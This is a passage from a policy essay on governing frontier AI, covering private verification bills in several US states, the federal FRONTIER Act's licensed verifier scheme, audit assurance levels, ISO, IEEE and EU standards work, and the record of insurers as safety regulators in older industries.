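Ball expects some developers to look for the most lenient certifier, and he proposes a collective penalty to deter them. If Company A and Company B both choose a lax certifier and B's model causes a major harm, the commission can revoke the certifier's licence, and both companies lose their immunity. A therefore has a reason to avoid a certifier with a poor reputation. Ball admits that the penalty is blunt. Developers may also doubt that the commission would use it, since revoking a popular certifier's licence would expose careful developers as well as careless ones to lawsuits.

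### What the states offer

California's Senate Bill 813 appeared in February 2025, two months before Ball's paper. Its early text had the Attorney General designate private certifiers for three-year terms, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025), and LegiPlex describes a legal presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. The bill is now law, though some trackers still show it in committee, where senators put it on a holding list in May 2025. The Assembly passed it 67 to 6 on 30 August 2026, and the Senate agreed 39 to 0 the same day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists it as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, dated 9 September.

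Legislators changed the bill substantially before enacting it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, describes a bill about a new state commission on AI standards. The enacted title is "Independent verification organizations". The presumption of reasonable care comes from an earlier version, so it is a poor guide to what a California developer now gains from verification.

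Ohio's House Bill 628 would give verified developers a rebuttable presumption, meaning a court would assume they were careful until the people suing them showed otherwise. People who sue for negligence already have to prove carelessness, so the presumption may change less than it seems to unless the law also requires stronger proof.

Connecticut offers a weaker reward still, giving verification some evidentiary weight in court. The governor signed the scheme on 2 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026). Under section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), which takes effect on 1 October 2027, the state's consumer protection department will run a pilot until 31 March 2031. According to the legislature's official analyses, the pilot replaces a substantially similar one in an earlier bill, which allowed at most five verifiers.

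| Legal reward | Where it appears | What happens when victims sue a verified developer |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity for customer misuse | Ball's proposal | The claim fails unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent |
| Rebuttable presumption | Early text of California SB 813; Ohio HB 628 | The court assumes reasonable care, and the victims must bring evidence to overcome it |
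| Evidentiary weight | Connecticut's pilot | The court may count the verification in the developer's favour |
| None | The federal FRONTIER Act | The case proceeds as it would have without verification |

Under Connecticut's act, each applicant to become a verifier proposes its own definition of an acceptable level of risk, along with the measurements and targets it will use, and the department decides which applicants to approve. This is looser than the arrangement described in Fathom's press release, which said verifiers would check AI products against safety standards set by the state. Connecticut has adopted the market that Hadfield and Clark proposed, but little of the democratic control. They wanted government to set the outcome so that private bodies would not decide how much risk the public should accept.

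In 2026, Illinois and New York adopted laws that require audits but do not license the auditors. This approach is quicker to set up because no agency has to examine applicants, but the government has no licence to withdraw if an auditor does poor work.

### The FRONTIER Act

Both kinds of check appear in the main federal bill. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a broad discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Under the draft, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have licensed the IVOs. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted a complaint about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime". In July, the two representatives turned one part of the draft into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R.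 9925).

The bill defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to "large" developers, which have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does. The auditor needs relevant expertise and must have no financial interest in the developer, but doesn't need a licence.

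A "very large" developer, meaning one that has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period, must also hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the plan and the developer's safeguards are good enough. This judgment is the main thing the IVO adds, because an auditor who only checks compliance could give a clean report to a developer that faithfully follows a weak plan.

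An IVO's work would run as follows:

1. The IVO applies to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Its application sets out the tests it will use, how it will keep them up to date and what qualifications its staff have. The Under Secretary can license it only after finding that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.
2. A very large developer hires the IVO and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer may impose reasonable security rules, but the IVO must report any material limit on what it could see.
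3. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, listing weaknesses and recommending corrections. It covers models that the developer uses internally as well as those it releases.
4. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion of its response.
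5. If the IVO concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model's development or use.
6. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the IVO loses its independence, seriously departs from its plan or relies on methods that have become obsolete. The same happens if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended a sufficient correction that the developer failed to make.

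The exception in the last step gives the IVO a selfish reason to report dangers in writing, because a verifier that has warned of a danger can keep its licence if the warning proves correct. This partly offsets its incentive to please the client. The Under Secretary can also order a further assessment at any time to check the IVO's findings.

The developer has less to fear from a bad report. It faces fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or missing a report, but the bill does not list rejecting a recommended correction among the violations for this part. Unless the Secretary found an imminent danger and stepped in, a developer could publish an unfavourable opinion and carry on, though its reputation would suffer.

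The bill also requires the IVO to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is very difficult. If they do, the model's safeguards are acceptable. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, through causes such as weapons assistance or a model that evades control. Read literally, this test would pass a model with $50 billion in expected benefits and a 5 percent chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, an expected loss of $25 billion. Congress would set the goal, as Hadfield and Clark recommend, but the IVO would have to estimate both the benefits and the risk.

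Supporters see this openness as a strength. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank where Ball has also been a fellow, prefers licensing to technical standards written into law because best practice will change. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that AI changes faster than any law can, and that competing verifiers held accountable for real-world outcomes can keep up. The rule against obsolete methods supports their case. But the duty to hire an IVO might not bind any developer until 18 months or more after the bill became law. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year after the first suitable licence to hire an IVO.

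The bill's narrow coverage weakens some of the original argument for a market. Hadfield and Clark suggested that a government could supervise five or ten private regulators more easily than 1,000 AI companies. But Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said in a statement from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that it covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. The government might then have to supervise as many verifiers as there are developers. Hadfield and Clark also warn that competition is hard to sustain when only two or three companies need the service. If six developers hired three IVOs, each IVO might have two clients, and losing one could cost it half its income. Weil distrusts paid verifiers because of this pressure to keep clients. The case for the bill depends more on expertise, since IVOs may be able to recruit specialists whom the Commerce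 Department can't.

The bill would give IVOs, but not developers, protection from lawsuits. Someone harmed in a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that carelessly passed a dangerous model would still risk its licence and its reputation. Without some protection, a small testing company might refuse the work, because one lawsuit over a catastrophe would ruin it. But Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies that failed before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning. The law had protected those agencies from liability for their errors, and no government body formally oversaw them. The bill would give IVOs similar protection but put them under government oversight.

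The FRONTIER Act would leave developers liable, so it could operate alongside an insurance mandate, whereas Ball's immunity could not. It would also preempt any state requirement that developers undergo audits for catastrophic risk. Connecticut's pilot might survive because it is voluntary.

OpenAI backed parts of the bill in September 2026. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for third-party assessment. The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it before then.

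### How deeply an auditor should look

A licence shows that a verifier is competent, but readers of its reports also need to know how much it was able to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for this. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing. His co-authors include Ball, Weil, Trout and Bengio, who do not necessarily agree with all of the paper. It defines a frontier system as one no more than a year behind the best.

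Auditors would check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company as well as its models, because a model that passes every test can still be dangerous if it is easy to steal or if the company's own staff use a more powerful version that outsiders never see.

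Private verifiers would need much more access than most outside testers now get. An auditor might interview staff and examine a model's internal workings, how the company trained it, how the company divides up its computing power and how managers decided that a release was safe. For the most sensitive material, a few members of the audit team could read documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise information that the company can't share directly.

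The scale has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | What the audit provides | Can auditors do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assurance mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of risks across the company | It is a near-term goal |
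| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, across the company's relevant systems and processes | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses to help people make pathogens. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the version the developer supplies and read its account of its safeguards. At AAL-2, the auditor might also look at internal test results and ask staff whether anyone had raised doubts. The auditor would need AAL-4 to be sure that the developer had not prepared a safer version for the audit.

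Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to start at AAL-1 and the leading companies to move up to AAL-2 soon. Smaller frontier developers could start now because AAL-1 is achievable with existing methods. The leaders warrant a closer look because, as Ball argues, new and dangerous capabilities are likely to appear at the frontier first, when society is least prepared for them. The FRONTIER Act's rules on access and its company-wide scope are closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1. At either level, a certificate still depends partly on the company's honesty.

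Audit findings can also go out of date within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. The paper therefore proposes that each finding state the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as management and safety culture periodically, repeat the review after a major release or a serious incident, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically. Ball's yearly audit would miss many changes between audits. The FRONTIER Act's six-monthly reports would miss fewer, since the IVO must also report when new information overturns its findings.

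To supervise the auditors, Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the accountants who audit companies listed in the United States. Government would give final approval to its standards, and bad auditors could lose their accreditation. They also call for waiting periods when people move between developers and auditors, and for contract terms that keep companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They consider it urgent to find other ways to pay auditors, whereas the FRONTIER Act would have each developer hire its own verifier.

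## The case for formal technical standards

Under the FRONTIER Act and Connecticut's pilot, each private verifier proposes its own tests, so two verifiers could judge the same developer by different measures. A formal standard would give auditors everywhere the same text to check developers against. Standards bodies can't force anyone to follow a standard, but customers, governments and courts can, and they often do in other industries.

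### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) traced how this happens. The paper was an early attempt to apply the lesson to AI, written while Cihon was a research affiliate at Oxford University. The simplest route is a contract. A multinational that wants its suppliers to handle data securely can require them to hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. By 2017 there were nearly 40,000 such certificates in 159 countries.

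Governments also use standards when they buy products and services. Public authorities in the European Union must draw on European or international standards where such standards exist. Managers at the US Department of Defense can write a software standard into a contract and then judge the contractor's work against it.

Whether a company followed a standard can be used as evidence for or against it in a negligence lawsuit. Cihon adds that compliance can lower insurance premiums. Legislators can also refer to standards without making them compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety plans, which makes it easier to see when they reject one.

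In principle, trade law could spread standards most widely. Members of the World Trade Organization that regulate a product must use international standards where these exist and are effective and appropriate. But countries do not have to regulate, and they may depart from a standard to address an urgent safety or security problem. The rule also covers only products and their related processes, so it could not spread a standard for basic AI research. Governments seldom litigate over the rule. Cihon cites a 2015 count of about 25,000 notices of national measures, 473 concerns and six disputes.

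Multinationals often spread rules to other countries. A company that must meet a standard in one large market may find it cheaper to meet it everywhere, and then it has a reason to want foreign rivals held to the same standard. After the United States restricted ozone-depleting chemicals, the manufacturer DuPont lobbied for a global ban.

Formal standards work best where companies benefit from following them. A phone is more useful if it can call other makes of phone, so manufacturers adopt a common protocol without being forced. Cihon calls this a network standard. A pollution standard costs the polluter money and mostly benefits other people, so someone has to enforce it. A standard against catastrophic AI risk would be like the pollution standard, since most of the victims would have no connection to the developer. Cihon warned that markets do less to spread a practice the further it is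 from any sale, and that a safety standard for fundamental research was unlikely without a concerted effort. At the time, the leading AI laboratories were largely absent from standards work.

Cihon's best evidence that companies will pay for an enforced standard is ISO 14001, which covers environmental management. Certification can cost more than $100,000 for each facility, yet by 2017 there were over 360,000 certificates in 171 countries. He also says that the standard has not solved the larger environmental problems.

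### From proposal to publication

ISO writes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology, in a subcommittee called SC 42. The voters are national standards bodies, one per country. Companies have no vote of their own, though their employees draft much of the text. A standard usually takes about three years and goes through these stages:

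1. A national body or another eligible group proposes the project. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve, and in a committee as large as SC 42 at least five must also promise experts to do the work.
2. Experts named by the national bodies write a working draft.
3. The committee's members comment on the draft, and the experts revise it until no important group has a sustained objection. Consensus in this sense doesn't require everyone to agree.
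4. All national bodies may vote on the resulting draft for 12 weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members voting are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. If the draft needs technical changes after that, a final version goes to an eight-week ballot under the same thresholds. Otherwise ISO and IEC can publish it directly.

The quarter rule lets a minority block a draft. If 30 participating countries cast the only votes, eight can stop a draft that the other 22 support.

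The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association best known for the Wi-Fi standard, develops standards through individuals or companies rather than countries. A sponsoring committee submits a project authorisation request explaining the proposed standard's scope and why it is needed. Once IEEE's standards board approves the request, a working group has up to four years to write the standard, and can ask for more time. Most AI working groups are open to any interested individual. The draft goes to a separate group of voters. At least 75 percent of them must return a ballot, and 75 percent of those voting yes or no must approve. The working group answers the objections, circulates any changes for another vote, and sends the result to the standards board.

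Cihon thought ISO and IEC were more promising venues for frontier AI standards than IEEE. Governments have more influence in the first two, and he found national regulations that required ISO standards but none that required IEEE ones.

### Who has a seat

Anyone can join an IEEE working group or ask a national body for a place, but the work takes years of meetings. A large company can pay an engineer to attend, while a consumer group has to find the money elsewhere, often from public funds in Europe. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry opened in September 2025, that the EU gives an average of €1.37 million a year to the main consumer organisation in standards work and €366,000 to the trade unions' confederation. Those sums cover standards of every kind, from toys to lifts. The groups report that even with this help, the length and cost of the process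 limit what they can contribute.

The complaint behind that inquiry came from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying. It had studied JTC 21, the committee that writes European AI standards. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up the committee in 2021 and run it. The group found that 54 of the committee's 143 members represented companies and 24 worked for consultancies, together 55 percent (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). In *Bias baked in* (2025), the group argued that corporations were writing the rules for their own products behind closed doors.

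The Commission replied with results from a March 2025 questionnaire, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both figures could be right, since a self-employed consultant might count as industry in the first and as independent in the second. Outsiders can't check, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and consultants don't have to name their clients.

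The Commission also argues that industry should have a central role in developing the standards, because its engineers have the necessary knowledge and will have to apply them. That is a good reason to include the engineers, but a weaker reason to keep their employers' names private. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

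Outsiders get one formal chance to object to a draft standard, during the public enquiry. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), anyone with an interest in a member country can comment at this stage, even if they don't belong to the national standards body. But by then the committee has made most of its choices.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

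ISO and IEC published their main certifiable AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation must define what the management system covers, assess the risks of its AI and decide how to treat them, assess the effects on individuals and society, audit itself, and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality and how people report concerns. The organisation may leave out controls that don't apply to it, but must justify each omission in writing.

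ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds to the general rules for certifiers of management systems, which already require them to be impartial. The new standard requires certifiers to use people who understand AI and its effects as well as auditing, and to allow enough time for the audit given the client's size and the complexity of its AI.

Anthropic announced a 42001 certificate in January 2025, six months before 42006 appeared. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have obtained certificates for particular cloud AI services. This fits Cihon's account of which standards spread on their own, because business customers ask for such certificates when choosing a supplier.

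Suppose a frontier developer wants a certificate for the development and sale of its models. The auditors first read its documents to see whether the system is complete on paper. They then visit, interview staff and trace a few real decisions through the records. For one model release, they might do the following:

| What the auditors check | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| The developer has a written method for assessing risk, and follows it | Whether the method finds the worst risks |
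| Managers have set criteria for acceptable risk | Whether the criteria are strict enough |
| Staff ran the planned tests for dangerous biological knowledge and kept the results | Whether a skilled attacker could get more out of the model |
| A manager with the proper authority approved the release | Whether the release was wise |
| Staff record incidents and correct their causes | How many incidents nobody noticed |

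A developer that passes the audit gets a certificate that lasts three years, with a shorter check every year. The certificate may not cover a more capable model that the developer uses only internally.

The second row of the table is the most important for catastrophic risk. Imagine that Developer A requires extra safeguards once a model can answer 60 percent of a set of expert questions on handling pathogens, and Developer B requires them only at 90 percent. Each has a model that scores 75 percent, so A adds the safeguards and B releases its model without them. Both have followed their own procedures, so both can be certified. An auditor could fault B for having no reasons for its threshold, but 42001 sets no numerical threshold that B has violated. A customer also would not learn either model's score from the certificates.

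IEEE's 7000 series addresses the product more directly on some questions, but not on catastrophic misuse. IEEE 7000 describes how engineers can identify ethical concerns and turn them into design requirements. Other standards in the series define levels of transparency or cover data privacy, algorithmic bias and the handling of employees' data. IEEE 7009, on fail-safe design, is the closest to concerns about losing control of an AI system, because it covers how an autonomous system should behave when something goes wrong. IEEE also runs a certification programme, CertifAIEd, in which trained assessors examine a product for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. A hospital could use it to compare triage tools, but an assessor following those criteria would have no reason to check whether a model can help write malware.

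### Europe's presumption of conformity

European law gives standards a more direct legal effect. The EU's AI Act states what a high-risk system must achieve, and the Commission asks the European standards organisations to work out the technical detail. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities treat it as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers unless there is evidence that it doesn't. A company can use another method, but then it has to prove that the method meets those requirements.

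The EU AI Act counts software for screening job applicants as high-risk, for example, so Article 17 requires a company that sells it to have a quality management system. If the company follows EN 18286, the European standard for such systems, it is presumed to comply with Article 17 but not with the Act's separate requirements on data or accuracy.

A 42001 certificate would not have given it even that. The Commission considered 42001 for the purpose and ruled it unsuitable because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in the aims of their management systems. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. A developer that expects no lawsuits from a flaw could therefore call it a small risk under ISO's definition even if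 it was a large one under the Act's.

Citation also brings standards under the courts' jurisdiction. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards, which are written at the Commission's request, as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in letting people read them. The Commission maintains that neither ruling gives the public access to drafts, which have no legal effect before citation.

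### Why the European standards came late

The Commission asked for the high-risk standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the committee missed that deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. A dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the requirements' level of detail and with how the standards fitted together.

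Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, blames the number and complexity of the standards, the limited resources of the standards bodies and the need for agreement in one of Europe's largest and most diverse committees. Some of the Act's requirements also had no equivalent in existing international work. Under the Commission's checklist, tests should be reproducible and leave no room for arbitrary choices. Such tests are familiar for physical products like helmets, but the committee also had to specify them for software that might violate fundamental rights.

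In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on a delayed standard if the public enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary. The drawback was that, if the vote was skipped, comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version. In a later account, Smith describes heated arguments among the experts over working methods and rules on participation.

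EN 18286 was the first of the high-risk standards to be finished. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The others were still in development that month.

By then the EU had changed the law to accommodate the delay in standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before many of the high-risk rules would have applied.

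| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring or law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission had proposed tying the dates to the standards, so that the rules would apply six or 12 months after it confirmed that the necessary tools were ready. A slow standards committee could then have delayed the rules, up to the plan's final deadlines. Parliament and the member states both refused and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary.

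Fixed dates remove that power but may leave companies with little time. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) estimate that providers need at least 12 months to put the standards into practice. (Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems.) By that estimate, the standards for listed uses should have been ready by 2 December 2026.

### General-purpose models and the code of practice

None of these standards covers the models that frontier developers build. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have been in force since August 2025. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested a standard for them. Developers rely instead on a code of practice that independent experts drafted and published in July 2025, with contributions from companies and civil society. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

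The Act lets developers use the code to show that they comply until a harmonised standard exists. Following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity, so it offers weaker legal protection than a standard would, but it was ready in about a year and specifically addresses frontier risks. Its safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also decide in advance what level of risk they will accept. Developers A and B could still choose different thresholds, but they would have to justify them to the EU's AI Office, which has been able to seek fines since August 2026.

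Parts of the code resemble a management standard. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for catastrophic risks. A developer must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report deals mostly with assigning responsibilities, because that part of the text most needed clarifying.

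### American drafts for frontier models

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, publishes voluntary guidance and contributes to international standards. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework helps organisations govern, map, measure and manage AI risks. The framework offers advice on what to consider and has no pass mark, so a company can say it uses the framework but can't earn a NIST certificate for it.

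NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, does more specific work on frontier models. In January 2025 it published a second draft of guidelines on misuse of the most capable models. The draft asks developers to predict dangerous capabilities, plan how to manage the risk before building a model, test the safeguards and hold back a release until the risk is under control. The guidelines are the closest American counterpart to the safety chapter of Europe's code. In January 2026 the centre released draft practices for testing language models with automated benchmarks, and the next month it started an initiative on standards for AI agents.

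NIST has also been trying to shorten the slowest part of the formal process. In its "zero drafts" pilot, it collects public views, writes a first text and offers it to a standards body as a starting point. The subjects so far are basic, including how to document models and test AI systems. Someone would still need to propose a formal standard that states how much biological or cyber risk is too much.

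### Pace, and the missing limit

Frontier AI changes a lot in three years. The committee started work on 42001 before ChatGPT existed and published it a year after ChatGPT's release. IEEE authorised its fail-safe project in 2017 and published the standard in 2024. Defenders reply that a management standard ages slowly, because a duty to test before release still makes sense when the tests change. 42001 does age slowly, but that is because it leaves the choice of tests to the developer.

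Several proposals call for drafting the technical parts outside the formal international bodies first. Cihon suggested developing some standards independently and then transferring them to an international body, which existing procedures allow. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the view that government AI safety institutes could write standards faster than ISO and IEC because of their expertise, though other countries might see the results as less legitimate. Private drafters can be even faster, as with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that insurers use. Faster drafting usually means that fewer people have agreed to the text, and broad agreement is the reason for using a formal standard.

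The lack of a limit on risk is a harder problem, because a faster committee would not solve it. Standards bodies set numerical limits in other fields. IEC 61508, on electronic safety systems, defines four levels of reliability. At the strictest level, a system in continuous use must average less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years. Engineers can design to such a limit because they know how often components fail and can calculate the effect of adding a spare. Nobody has comparable data on how often a model would give decisive help to someone making a pathogen.

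Even with the data, someone would have to decide how many expected deaths are tolerable. Hadfield and Clark's objection to leaving such choices to industry engineers applies fully here, so it is more defensible for legislators to set the limit and for standards bodies to specify how to measure whether a developer has met it. The AI Act attempts this for high-risk systems, although it states its goals in words such as "appropriate" and leaves the committee to make them precise. Measurement is the less developed of the two tasks for frontier models, and a law that set a limit today would have to rely on tests that no standards body has yet agreed.

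## Doubts about insurers as regulators, and their record in other industries

An insurer can write a safety requirement into next year's policy and turn away any customer who won't meet it, without waiting for a standards body to agree on a test. Weil's and Trout's arguments both depend on insurers using this power well enough to prevent more harm than their cover encourages. Scholars disagree about whether insurers will manage this, and both sides rely on what happened in older industries.

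### The theory and its critics

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argued that insurers could sometimes replace government safety regulators because they are better at collecting and using information about risk. Unlike an agency, an insurer that misjudges a risk pays for the resulting accidents. A condensed version, the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, gives the example of Lojack, a transmitter that helps police recover stolen cars. Lojack deters thieves in general, so it also protects people who didn't buy it. A car owner has no reason to pay for that wider protection, but an insurer that covers many of the neighbours' cars does, and insurers often take 20 percent off the premium for cars with Lojack.

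Ben-Shahar and Logue also think that premium discounts waste less money than mandates. A factory that can install a safety device cheaply will do so to lower its premium, and a factory that can't will pay the higher premium. A government rule typically requires every factory to install the device, even where doing so is expensive.

Abraham and another law professor, Daniel Schwarcz, made the general case against this view in 2022. Their main objection rests on the same comparison as Trout's test. If a homeowner would have bought a smoke alarm without insurance, but once insured buys one only because her insurer insists, her house is no safer than it would have been without insurance. They argue that most of insurers' safety work only reduces the extra risk that insurance itself creates.

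They also doubt that an insurer can keep the benefit of making a developer safer, a point that Trout accepts. Suppose an insurer spends $5 million helping a developer cut its expected claims from $10 million a year to $6 million. The insurer saves $4 million in the first year. At renewal, a rival that spent nothing can offer the safer developer a lower premium and take the business. The first insurer has then lost $1 million on work that would have paid for itself in 15 months, so it won't do the same again. Competition can also weaken scrutiny. If two insurers quote similar prices and only one demands to see a developer's internal test results, the developer will probably choose the other.

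An insurer can protect its finances by excluding a risk or lowering the policy's limit, which costs it less than making customers safer but leaves the loss with the developer or the victims. CSIS describes insurers' current treatment of AI as "regulating by withdrawal". Insurers can also focus on limiting lawsuits. Trout cites research finding that employment insurers mostly coached employers on avoiding discrimination lawsuits and did less to improve the workplace. Insurers of company directors often did little to prevent corporate misconduct. Courts can hold insurers liable for the safety services they provide, which gives insurers a reason to provide fewer.

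Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, argue that insurers can profit from keeping risks high, because dangerous conditions increase demand for cover. Abraham and Schwarcz dispute this claim, which is also hard to reconcile with car insurers' lobbying for compulsory airbags.

### Boilers, fires and reactors

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, when boiler explosions were common in American industry. Its engineers inspected each boiler before the company insured it and regularly afterwards. Explosions became much rarer over the following decades, but better steel, state inspection laws and a national boiler code published in 1915 all helped, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the insurer. Boilers were also unusually well suited to oversight by an insurer. An inspector could see corrosion or a faulty valve, and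 an explosion often wrecked the customer's own factory, so the insurer paid for much of the damage.

Fire insurers had a different advantage, because a fire-resistant house also protects the houses beside it. When Philadelphia grew tenfold in the 1700s, insurers encouraged people to build in brick, spread advice on preventing fires and improved firefighters' equipment, according to Trout. Later, insurers developed many of the standards behind American fire codes. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, present Philadelphia as a model for AI. (Dattani and Kvist founded the AI insurer where Trout now works.)

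Fire insurers' attempts to prevent fires are well documented, but it is hard to tell how many fires they prevented, because cities were also building water systems and hiring professional firefighters. There is some better evidence on monopoly insurers, which cover every home in an area. Trout cites research on Swiss housing insurance to show that they invest more in prevention. The Swiss monopolies are public bodies, though, so this research supports having a single insurer more than having a private one.

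Nuclear power is the example closest to what Trout wants for AI. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies, covers operators' liability to outsiders. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects reactors regularly and adds a surcharge where it finds problems. It was already operating when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, which sceptics see as a failure of the pool. Trout concedes they have a point, though nobody can know how many accidents there would have been without it.

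After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants, grade them and collect good practices. They also set up a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which sells only to INPO's members and uses its inspections to set premiums. INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but it once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator.

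Trout reports that serious safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen by more than 90 percent, and he gives insurers a good deal of the credit. But the federal regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and INPO's influence depended partly on the regulator's power to revoke a licence. The fall in incidents is well documented, but it is unclear how much of it the insurers achieved by themselves.

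The operators also acted late. A 1975 law had already made them share the cost of each other's worst accidents, but they created both bodies only after the meltdown. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to come out, and other operators pressed them to settle. Their shared reputation gave operators a reason both to make plants safer and to keep evidence from the public.

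### Operating theatres and workplaces

Malpractice insurers helped make anaesthesia safer mainly by supplying data. In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists began studying insurers' files on closed claims, looking for patterns that a single hospital would see too rarely to notice. Breathing problems turned out to be a leading cause of death and brain damage, and reviewers thought better monitoring would have prevented many of these cases. The society adopted monitoring standards in 1986, and devices that track a patient's blood oxygen became routine.

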